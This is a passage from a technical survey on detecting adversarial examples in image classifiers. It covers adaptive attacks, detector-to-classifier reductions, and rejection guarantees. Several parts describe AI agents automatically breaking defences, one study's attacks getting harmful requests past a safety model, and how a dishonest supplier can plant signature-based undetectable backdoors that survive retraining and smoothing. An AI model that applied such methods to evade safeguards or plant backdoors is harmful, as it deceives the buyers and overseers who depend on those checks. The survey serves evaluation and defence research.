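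The ℓ2 result on CIFAR-10 is partly due to the radius. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so an ℓ2 radius of 3.0 allows every change that the ℓ∞ test allows, and many others. So we can't tell how much of the rise from 57% to 96% comes from the unfamiliar norm and how much from the larger changes allowed. STL-10 photographs have nine times as many pixels, and at full size the same ℓ∞ change has an ℓ2 length of about 5.2. The ℓ2 limit is therefore relatively strict on STL-10, which may explain why the verifier missed fewer of those attacks.

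During training, the attack also pushes the classifier's internal features toward those of clean images in the target class, which seems to make detection worse. Without this extra objective, the verifier missed 51.1% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 instead of 57.2%, although it was less accurate on clean images.

### How far AI agents can automate the testing

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, although the designers of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that such attacks could not be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a tool that searches through combinations of known techniques for the best attack on a given defence. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found 3.0–50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the standard collection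 of attacks. On the rest, it did about as well or slightly better.

AI agents can go further, because they can read a defence's code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do this on 51 defences with the original research code and 24 that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises. Some of the defences are detectors, and others try to label altered images correctly. An agent breaks a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half the accuracy on clean images.

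| Agent | Real-world defences broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Much of the difficulty was in getting old research code to work. In an earlier version of the study, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet through four stages. It got 31 of the 51 real-world defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, carried out a working one-step attack on 13 and completed a full attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

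The 37% is best treated as a minimum, because it comes from models of mid-2025 and current ones are much more capable. Newer studies of automated attacks mostly concern language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. *Claudini* reports that one of the new algorithms got up to 80% of a set of dangerous requests past a safety model, compared with less than 50% for earlier methods. *AutoDojo* (2026) used automated attacks on defences against malicious instructions hidden in the data that an AI agent reads. Of five defences that had held up well against fixed attacks, four failed against the automated ones.

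A designer can now use an agent as a first test of a detector for a few dollars. A successful attack shows that the detector is insecure, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the detector is secure, because an awkward piece of code may have stopped the agent.

### Attackers who know less

People often object that these tests assume too much, since real attackers rarely have a detector's code and parameters. The objection is fair for some applications, and a sensitivity check may well stop people who reuse ready-made adversarial images. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues accept that the right test depends on the purpose, and that a spam filter whose model attackers can't access needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system.

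However, they see no justification for assuming that the attacker doesn't know a detector exists, and they argue that a designer can't expect the method to stay secret. A good secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker must be unable to work it out by submitting inputs. An encryption key meets both conditions. The parameters of a trained detector are a poor secret because replacing them means training a new detector.

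Even a new detector may not help much, because attacks on one detector often work on another of the same type. Carlini and Wagner tested this by dividing the training data in half and training a separate detector on each half. The attacker had full access to one detector and tried to evade the other. The attack succeeded on 84% of examples against the detector that reads internal features, and on 98% when the changes were 28% larger. It also succeeded on 98% against the detector with an extra class for adversarial images. Against the density check, the attacker did as well with only 5% of the training data as with full knowledge.

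An attacker can also work without a copy of the system. The Boundary attack, for example, uses only the labels the system returns. According to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, it often finds changes nearly as small as those found by the best gradient attacks, but it has to submit many more inputs.

New random numbers that the system draws for each input are a better secret, because they are useless to an attacker after use. The dropout detector relied on such numbers, and of the detectors, it forced the largest increase in the attacker's changes on CIFAR-10.

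## Checking a detection claim against the best robust classifiers

Breaking a detector with an adaptive attack takes skill and time, so readers of a new detection paper need a quicker way to judge whether its numbers are plausible. Tramèr provided one by proving that a detector robust to changes of size ε yields a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. Researchers have tested robust classifiers much more thoroughly than detectors, so if a reported detection rate implies a classifier far better than any that exists, the rate is probably too high.

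### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector has a robust accuracy with detection of 90% at radius ε. For 90% of images, the system accepts the clean version with the correct label, and it either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε. Tramèr uses this detector to build a classifier that never rejects. It handles an input z as follows:

1. Run the detector, and if it accepts z, output the label.
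2. If it rejects z, search within ε/2 of z for an input that it accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If no such input exists, output a random label.

This classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 90% at radius ε/2. To see why, suppose an attacker moves x, one of the 90% of images, to an input z at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, there is always an accepted input for the search to find, because the detector accepts x and x is within ε/2 of z. Any input x′ that the search finds is at most ε/2 from z, and therefore at most ε from x. Since the detector accepts x′, its label must be correct.

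For example, suppose the inputs are single numbers, with clean cats at 0 and clean dogs at 10. The detector accepts anything up to 1 as a cat and anything from 9 up as a dog. It is robust at ε = 8, because an attacker can move a cat no further than 8, where the detector rejects it. If the attacker moves a cat to 4, the classifier searches from 0 to 8 and finds only inputs that the detector accepts as cats. If the attacker moves it to 5, which is more than ε/2, the search runs from 1 to 9 and could return either label.

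Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two between detection and correction. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. After one or two flipped bits, the receiver sees a mixture of 0s and 1s and can tell that an error occurred. Choosing the nearest valid message corrects one flip but not two. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to valid messages, and the search corresponds to choosing the nearest one.

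Because of the factor of two, detection can still be easier than classification at the same radius. Tramèr gives 79% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2022 at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, for networks trained without external data. At 8/255, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists about 64% for similar networks. A detector with 79% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 would therefore have been consistent with the known results, even though that is about 15 points higher than the accuracy of these classifiers at the same radius.

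Limits on robust classifiers imply limits on detectors at twice the radius. Suppose that, on some task, every classifier with a clean error of at most 5% has a robust error of at least 50% at radius ε. Then every detector with a clean error of at most 5%, counting false alarms as errors, has a robust error with detection of at least 50% at radius 2ε. If a detector did better, it could be turned into a classifier that violates the assumed limit. Tramèr's paper gives the detector's radius as ε/2 here, but the theorem supports only 2ε. Known limits of this kind include a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy and a need for more training data. Limits that come from computing time don't carry over, because the classifier built from the detector is extremely slow.

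### From a classifier to a detector

The converse starts with a classifier whose robust accuracy is 90% at radius ε/2. The detector searches within ε/2 of the received input for a point that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if there is one. The combined system's robust accuracy with detection is at least 90% at radius ε.

For the proof, take an image x for which the classifier gives the correct label at every point within ε/2. The detector accepts x because the search finds no other label. Suppose an attacker moves x to z, at most ε away, and the detector accepts z. Every point within ε/2 of z has the same label as z. The midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so it has both z's label and x's correct label, which must therefore be the same.

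This is the certify-or-reject rule with half the radius, and it rejects fewer clean images. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) reports that a smoothed CIFAR-10 network has certified accuracies of 41.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 34.2% at a radius of 1. Against an attacker with a radius of 1, the robust accuracy with detection would therefore be 34.2% under the full-radius rule and 41.4% under the half-radius rule.

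But the half-radius rule protects fewer originals. Suppose an image lies 0.3ε from a flat boundary, and an attacker moves it by ε straight across, to 0.7ε beyond the boundary. The half-radius rule accepts this input with the wrong label, while the full-radius rule rejects it. Robust accuracy with detection counts the image as a failure under both rules, because both reject the clean original. However, an attacker who can choose which image to alter would look for originals like this one, so the full-radius rule is safer against such an attacker.

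The half-radius rule runs quickly if certificates take little compute. SortNet, the certified network from earlier sections, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The half-radius rule turns it into a detector with the same robust accuracy with detection at 16/255. The network with several rejection classes can reach at most 33.75% at that radius, so training a network to reject did worse there than applying the rule to an existing network.

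Tramèr made a similar comparison with the certified results available in 2022, and they nearly matched:

| Detector's ℓ∞ radius | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The detector is the rejection-class network of Sheikholeslami and colleagues, so its figures may include images that it rejects even when they are clean.

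### Applying the theorem to a published claim

Most detection papers don't report robust accuracy with detection, but a reader can calculate a lower limit from the usual error rates:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false alarm rate − miss rate − clean error.

The miss rate is 100% minus the detection rate. The false alarm and miss rates must come from the same threshold, so an AUC alone isn't enough.

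The reader then halves the attack radius and looks up the best robust accuracy of any classifier at that radius, for the same data and norm. If the detector's figure is much higher, either its designers have made an unreported breakthrough in robust classification, or the detector is weaker than they believe.

The formula subtracts some images more than once, such as those that the classifier mislabels and the detector also rejects, so the true figure could be higher, which would make the claim even more surprising. However, the formula assumes that the reported miss rate holds against the strongest possible attack. Many designers measured it only against fixed attacks, so the check shows what their results would imply if no better attack existed.

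Tramèr applies the check to a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues. Their results give a robust accuracy with detection of 75% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at a radius of 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr found had 30%.

A second case is a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, who did use an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, their classifier had a clean error of 5%. At an ℓ2 radius of 4, the detector missed at most 19% of attacks with a false alarm rate of at most 20%. The calculation is

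100% − 5% − 19% − 20% = 56%.

This implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a radius of 2, where Tramèr's comparison classifier had only 10%.

The same detector's MNIST result is even less plausible. The reported rates are at most 5% misses and 20% false alarms at an ℓ2 radius of 8.9, but the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class is much smaller. An attacker could often replace the digit with a genuine one from another class, and the detector would accept most of these replacements because it accepts at least 80% of clean digits.

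### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr checked 14 detectors in this way. The table lists each one under its designers' names, and two appear twice because their designers tested them on two datasets.

| Detector | Data | Detector's radius | Implied robust accuracy at half the radius | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues (2017) | MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
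| Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) | MNIST | ℓ2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | MNIST | ℓ2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Yin and colleagues (2020) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues (2017) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu (2019) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
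| Roth and colleagues (2019) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues (2018) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Xu and colleagues (2018) | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Ma and Liu (2019) | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Jha and colleagues (2019) | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
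| Yu and colleagues (2019) | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than the best one in the comparison, which none of the papers mentioned. Tramèr's main explanation for these results is that most designers never tested their detectors against an adaptive attack, and those who did probably used one that was too weak.

The check can miss a bad detector. The noise test of Roth and colleagues passes easily, at 66% against the best classifier's 79%, and the step-count test of Yu and colleagues exceeded the best classifier by only two points. Adaptive attacks defeated both. A suspicious result is therefore a good reason to look for a stronger attack, but the search is still needed when the check finds nothing suspicious.

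### The comparison in 2026

Classifiers have improved since 2022, which makes some old detection claims less surprising. RobustBench tests classifiers with AutoAttack and lowers a score if someone finds a stronger attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) as the leader on CIFAR-10.

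Two papers report higher figures than those on the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues trained large transformers on a mixture of real and generated images (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). Wang, Li and colleagues trained a billion-parameter network for ImageNet, using more than a billion images from the web (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024).

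| Data | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 97.00% | 86.06% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.45% | 44.07% | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |
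| ImageNet | ℓ2, 2 | 83.9% | 70.4% | Wang and colleagues |

These figures are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. The network MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists the network as the most robust, with the old score. If a record is too high, the check is easier for detectors to pass.

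Few of the records use the exact radius the check needs, but a record at a nearby radius is often enough, because a classifier's robust accuracy can't rise as the radius grows. For example, the detector of Lee and colleagues implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. That classifier would also have at least 81% at 8/255, where the record is 74.97%.

| Detector | Implied classifier | Closest current result | Still beyond the best classifiers? |
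|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 90% at ℓ2 0.85 | 86.06% at 0.5 | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 81% at ℓ∞ 10/255 | 74.97% at 8/255 | Yes |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | CIFAR-10, 80% at ℓ∞ 13/255 | 74.97% at 8/255 | Yes |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, 76% at ℓ∞ 5/255 | 71.0% at 4/255 | Yes |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 75% at ℓ2 1.45 | 25.8% certified at 1.5 | Probably |
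| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 56% at ℓ2 2.0 | 16.6% certified at 2.0 | Probably |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet, 67% at ℓ2 0.5 | 70.4% at 2 | No |
| Ma and Liu | ImageNet, 68% at ℓ∞ 1/255 | 71.0% at 4/255 | No |

The two worked cases are less certain because no record exists for ℓ2 radii near 1.45 or 2. The certified figures come from *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, which tested a 2019 network on 500 images. These figures are lower limits. The one at radius 2 is already higher than the 10% in Tramèr's comparison, so the 10% was not the best available. Miller and colleagues' detector still implies a classifier about 49 points better than the certified figure at radius 1.5, and Raghuram and colleagues' detector implies one about 39 points better than the figure at 2.0. Progress at nearby radii has been much slower. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing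 Against Covariate Shift* (2025) set new certified records at radii of 0.75 and 1.0, with gains of 2.7 and 3.8 points.

The verdict changes for Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing and for Ma and Liu's ImageNet result. The comparison with Wang and colleagues' network isn't quite fair, since that network had over a billion additional training images, but the verdicts would probably change even without those images. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, Swin-L has 78.9% clean accuracy and 59.6% robust accuracy at 4/255. Interpolating linearly between these points gives about 74% robust accuracy at 1/255, above the 68% that Ma and Liu's detector implies. The same calculation for the smaller Swin-B gives about 69% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, slightly above the 67% for feature squeezing.

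After these changes, the check no longer gives a reason to doubt these two results, but the detectors are no more secure. Ma and Liu's CIFAR-10 result still looks doubtful, because it implies 96% robust accuracy at 2/255, and the network with the ℓ∞ record reaches only 95.76% on clean images.

For the other detectors in the survey, no record is close enough to settle the question. An evaluator could fill these gaps by downloading networks from RobustBench and running AutoAttack on them at the required radius. A network trained for a different radius may do worse than one trained for the required radius, so the result may underestimate the best possible classifier.

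The records are also a useful baseline for a new detector, since a robust classifier can score well on robust accuracy with detection without having a detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier missed 57.2% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and had a false alarm rate of 5.6%. By the formula, its robust accuracy with detection is at least 37.2% minus the clean error. That result is plausible, but the leading network on RobustBench gets 73.71% at the same radius without rejecting any inputs.

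A designer might still prefer a detector because robust classifiers make more mistakes on clean images. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench had an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. The ten most robust ImageNet networks averaged 77.94%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary network. A detector leaves the ordinary classifier in place, but its false alarms can easily reduce accuracy on clean images by more than these differences.

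### Whether extra computing could explain the gap

Nobody can run Tramèr's constructed classifier on real images, because its search is a hard optimisation problem over thousands of pixel values and no known method solves such problems reliably for neural networks. A robust detector would therefore not produce a practical robust classifier.

A detector that worked as claimed would still give an explicit recipe for a robust classifier, using an existing network and no additional training data. The classifier would gain its robustness only by spending more time on each input. The check depends on this being implausible, so it assumes that extra computation at test time does not add much robustness.

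Tramèr's evidence for the assumption is indirect. For one artificial task, researchers proved that a more robust classifier needs more data, however much computation it uses. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the errors on new images seem to come from a lack of data rather than computation.

Using more compute for training improves robustness, but slowly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates that matching people on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs, even with unlimited data. People score only about 90% on these images because roughly a tenth of them no longer fit their original labels.

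There is less evidence about the effect of extra computation at test time. The classifier in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* adjusts each input to make it more typical of the images a diffusion model has learned, then uses the same model to choose a label. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.67%, less than a percentage point above Wu and colleagues' transformer. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues list a network whose robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 rose from 57.7% to 59.4% when it processed images at 320 by 320 pixels instead of 224 by 224, roughly doubling the number of pixels.

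These gains are tiny compared with the 45 points in Miller and colleagues' case. But neither method comes close to the exhaustive search in the theorem, so they don't rule out a large gain from much more computation. RobustBench, the main leaderboard, can't settle this either, because it excludes classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input. It excludes them because such defences often make attacks harder to carry out without making the classifier much more robust.

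The assumption is weakest for certified defences. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a network trained on adversarial examples by checking every image within ε, and this would probably give much higher certified accuracies than current practical methods do. A certified detector that far exceeded the best certified classifier would therefore not be suspicious, and its claim would need a correct proof in any case. The theorem alone does not guarantee the close match in the certified results.

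### Attacks without a true distance

The first theorem also requires a true distance, one for which two changes of size ε/2 never add up to a change larger than ε. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms satisfy this condition, but patch size does not. In a patch attack, the attacker replaces one connected area of the picture, up to a maximum size, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign.

Suppose a detector is robust to any single patch of up to 100 pixels. An attacker places a 50-pixel patch in the top left corner of a picture, and the detector rejects it. The constructed classifier then searches for a picture the detector accepts by changing another 50-pixel patch, and finds one by changing the bottom right corner. This picture differs from the original in two opposite corners, and a single patch covering both would be almost as large as the whole picture, so the detector may accept it with a wrong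 label. The theorem therefore doesn't link a high detection rate against patches to the robustness of classifiers, and the check doesn't apply.

The converse needs a further condition, although Tramèr states it for every true distance. Its proof uses a point halfway between the original and altered inputs, which doesn't always exist. The three-bit code is a counterexample when distance is the number of changed bits. A receiver who chooses the nearest valid message can correct any single flip, and therefore every change of size up to 1.5, because only whole bits can flip. The converse would then give a detector for changes of size 3, but three flips turn 000 into 111, which the detector has to accept as a valid message. The same problem can arise for attacks that change a limited number of pixels by any amount. For the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the midpoint always exists and both theorems hold.

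## What learning theory and cryptography allow a detector to promise

Certificates cover only changes within ε, but an attacker may make larger, visible changes. Spammers, for example, lay large coloured rectangles over explicit photographs to get them past filters. No classifier can be right about every possible input, because its training data may contain no information about some of them. A guarantee that covers arbitrary inputs therefore has to let the system reject some. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2020 that a learner can limit both its wrong answers and its false alarms, even when the test inputs are arbitrary, if it sees them as a batch before deciding which to reject.

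### Rejecting part of a batch

The learner first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples of honest inputs. The attacker, who knows the training data, the classifier and the learner's code, then takes n new honest inputs and replaces any number of them with anything. The learner receives this batch without labels and chooses which inputs to reject.

The proof assumes that the true labels follow a fixed rule from a known class of two-label classifiers, and that this class has a limited VC dimension d, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, the classifiers that label a number "positive" if it lies in some interval have VC dimension 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points positive, negative, positive in that order.

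The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train h to make no mistakes on the training examples.
2. Among the classifiers in the class that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most accepted test inputs.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share τ of the batch, reject every input on which the two disagree, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and accept the rest.

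Suppose h labels the interval from 0.40 to 0.60 positive, and the nearest negative training example above it is at 0.63. An attacker fills half the batch with inputs near 0.61. The interval from 0.40 to 0.62 fits the training data equally well but disagrees with h on all of these inputs, so the algorithm rejects everything between 0.60 and 0.62. This causes few false alarms, because no training example fell there.

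When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a share τ of the accepted inputs. The true labelling rule is one of the classifiers considered in step 2 and disagrees with h wherever h is wrong, so a larger share of errors would have kept the algorithm running. False alarms are rare because the algorithm never rejects a training example and runs for fewer than 1/τ rounds. A region that contains all n training examples and comes from such a simple procedure is unlikely to exclude many new inputs from the same source.

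With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that the system accepts and mislabels is at most τ, and so is the share of the original honest inputs that it would reject, where

τ = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, the first term is √(0.0002 × 17.6), or 0.0593, and the second is 0.00007. The attacker can therefore get at most about 5,900 wrong answers accepted, and the system rejects at most about 5,900 of the 100,000 honest inputs.

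This promise applies to the batch as a whole, not to each input. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer may well get it, whereas a guaranteed detector rejects every label-changing input within ε. But this promise allows changes of any size and covers whether labels are correct, not just whether they are unchanged.

### What the guarantee requires

The theorem holds for any distribution of honest inputs, but the bound is useful only when the class is simple. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of parameters. If d were one million, the learner would need about 53 million labelled examples before the bound fell below 100%.

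Step 2 is also hard to compute. It requires a program that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset, including one with contradictory labels. This is NP-hard even for some very simple classes of classifiers. Ordinary network training can replace this program, but then the proof no longer applies.

Mislabelled data weaken the guarantee. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of the inputs, no learner can guarantee that both error rates stay below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this limit is 5%.

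The learner must examine the whole batch to catch an attacker who repeatedly submits one known mistake. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated this attack by taking one misclassified image of each of eight handwritten letters and making 3,000 copies, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. SelectiveNet, a classifier with a built-in reject option, failed on these copies because it evaluates each image separately. A simplified version of the batch method, which trains a second model to distinguish the test inputs from the training inputs, kept both errors and false alarms low.

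For some specially constructed classes, no learner can improve on a rate of about √(d/n), even with unlimited computing time, because the examples don't contain enough information to do better.

### Cheaper rejections and faster algorithms

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, got around this limit by charging a fixed cost α for each rejection, where a wrong answer costs 1. Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training data and chooses the rejections that minimise the worst total cost any of them could imply. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost per test input is at most

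α × (share of inputs altered) + (2d log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ))/n.

The second term shrinks much faster than Rejectron's τ as the number of examples grows. The table shows both for d = 10 and δ = 1%:

| Examples (n) | Rejectron's τ | Second term with a fixed rejection cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17.0% | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 5.9% | 0.36% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0% | 0.04% |

If a rejection counts as a tenth of an error and the attacker alters 5% of 100,000 inputs, the average cost is at most 0.5% + 0.36% = 0.86%. The system therefore accepts at most about 860 wrong answers. It rejects at most about 8,600 inputs, and can reach that limit only if it makes no errors. The two columns limit different quantities. Rejectron's limit on false alarms holds however many inputs the attacker alters, while the fixed-cost bound gets looser as the attacker alters more.

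*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) reduces the computation with an algorithm called Slice-and-Dice, which first separates the inputs that h labels 0 from those it labels 1. In each group, it trains classifiers to pick out inputs from the test batch while almost never picking out a training input. This requires only a learner that can handle errors in one direction, which is probably an easier problem than the one Rejectron has to solve. Kalai and Kanade also proved that no weaker kind of learner would be enough.

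The problem remains hard even for classifiers with a flat boundary. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, compared learners that reject individual inputs with learners that may only accept or reject the whole test set. They showed how to turn any efficient learner for the second task, which looks easier, into an efficient learner for the first. An efficient method for flat boundaries that works on every distribution would therefore solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. The obstacle is computing time on the worst possible distributions. It disappears if, before seeing the test set, the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) avoids it by assuming that the training inputs follow a particular, well-behaved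 distribution.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems have to answer before they see a whole batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model for this case. Legitimate inputs arrive in a stream, and an attacker can insert any number of others. The learner is penalized for every wrong answer and for every legitimate input it rejects, but not for rejecting an inserted input. It learns the true label after each round.

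A learner that knows the distribution of honest inputs can limit both its mistakes and its rejections of honest inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that over T rounds, such a learner can keep to at most d log(1 + T)/log(4/3) mistakes and two rejected honest inputs on average. For d = 10 and 100,000 rounds, that is at most 400 mistakes. The learner measures how much the classifiers that still fit the data disagree on typical honest inputs. It answers only when a wrong answer would eliminate a large part of this disagreement, which limits its mistakes.

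Knowing the distribution is a strong assumption. Edelman and Goel (2026) showed in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that when the learner doesn't know it, some problems force a total of about √T mistakes and false alarms, even when d is 1. In their construction, the stream consists of about √T blocks of √T inputs each. Every block looks like a plausible source of honest inputs, but only one is honest. Rejecting an input therefore has about a 1/√T chance of causing a false alarm, and answering has a similar chance of causing a mistake. Over T rounds, the expected total is about √T, whatever the learner does and however much computing time it has.

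*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension without knowing the distribution, if the attacker fixes the inserted inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then closed the gap between the known methods and the known limits. They showed that a learner can hold both mistakes and false alarms to about √(dT), and that on some problems no learner can do better on both. With d = 10 and T = 100,000, that is about 1,000 of each, up to a constant factor. Their method also works, at nearly the same rate, when the system learns the true label only after it gives an answer, which is closer to how most detectors operate.

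### Backdoors that a dishonest trainer can plant

These guarantees assume that whoever trains the system is honest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed what a dishonest supplier can do. In their example, a bank buys a loan classifier that the supplier has built to approve any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested. The supplier then sells these changes to applicants.

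The method uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, with which anyone can check a signature but not produce one. The supplier proceeds as follows:

1. Generate the two keys and build the public one into the classifier.
2. Reserve a small part of every input, such as the lowest bits of certain pixels, as a place for a signature.
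3. Add a check to the classifier. If the reserved part contains a valid signature of the rest of the input, the classifier gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise, it gives its normal answer.
4. To attack an input, sign it with the secret key and write the signature into the reserved part.

A common kind of signature is 512 bits long. Writing it into the lowest bits of 512 pixel values changes each value by at most one brightness step. The total change to the image is at most 0.09 in ℓ2 distance, which is less than the smallest radius in most of the tests in earlier sections.

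A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the honest one. No efficient program can do this if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and their existence is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography. A tester with unlimited computing time could find a valid signature by trying every possibility. The method works on any classifier, including one trained on natural photographs.

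This backdoor is hidden only from someone who submits inputs and reads the answers. Someone who examines the network's weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also built backdoors that no efficient test can find, even when given the weights and training data. The supplier runs the standard training program and tampers only with its random numbers. These versions apply to networks with one hidden layer and random features, and their proofs rest on stronger assumptions, such as the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

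*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and studies backdoors that are statistically hidden from someone who has the weights. The honest and backdoored networks follow almost the same distribution, so the weights don't contain enough information to tell them apart, even with unlimited computing time.

An evaluator can conclude little from a failed attack if the supplier may be dishonest. Suppose a perfect training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. A dishonest supplier could deliver a version in which every input has one, and an evaluator who saw only its answers would not notice the difference. A detector is also a classifier, with the answers "accept" and "reject", so a backdoor could make it accept anything the supplier signs.

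Further training by the buyer may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a supplier can rewrite any network, making it only slightly larger, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who cannot find a backdoor can sometimes disable it. Randomized smoothing is a partial remedy because its random noise would destroy a signature in the lowest bits of an image, but the buyer has to know roughly how large the supplier's changes are. A supplier who expects the noise can make larger changes and use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives.

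Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a supplier can also defeat smoothing by corrupting the answers for the whole neighbourhood around an input they want mislabelled. Nearly all the noisy copies of that input then get the same wrong label, which smoothing returns.

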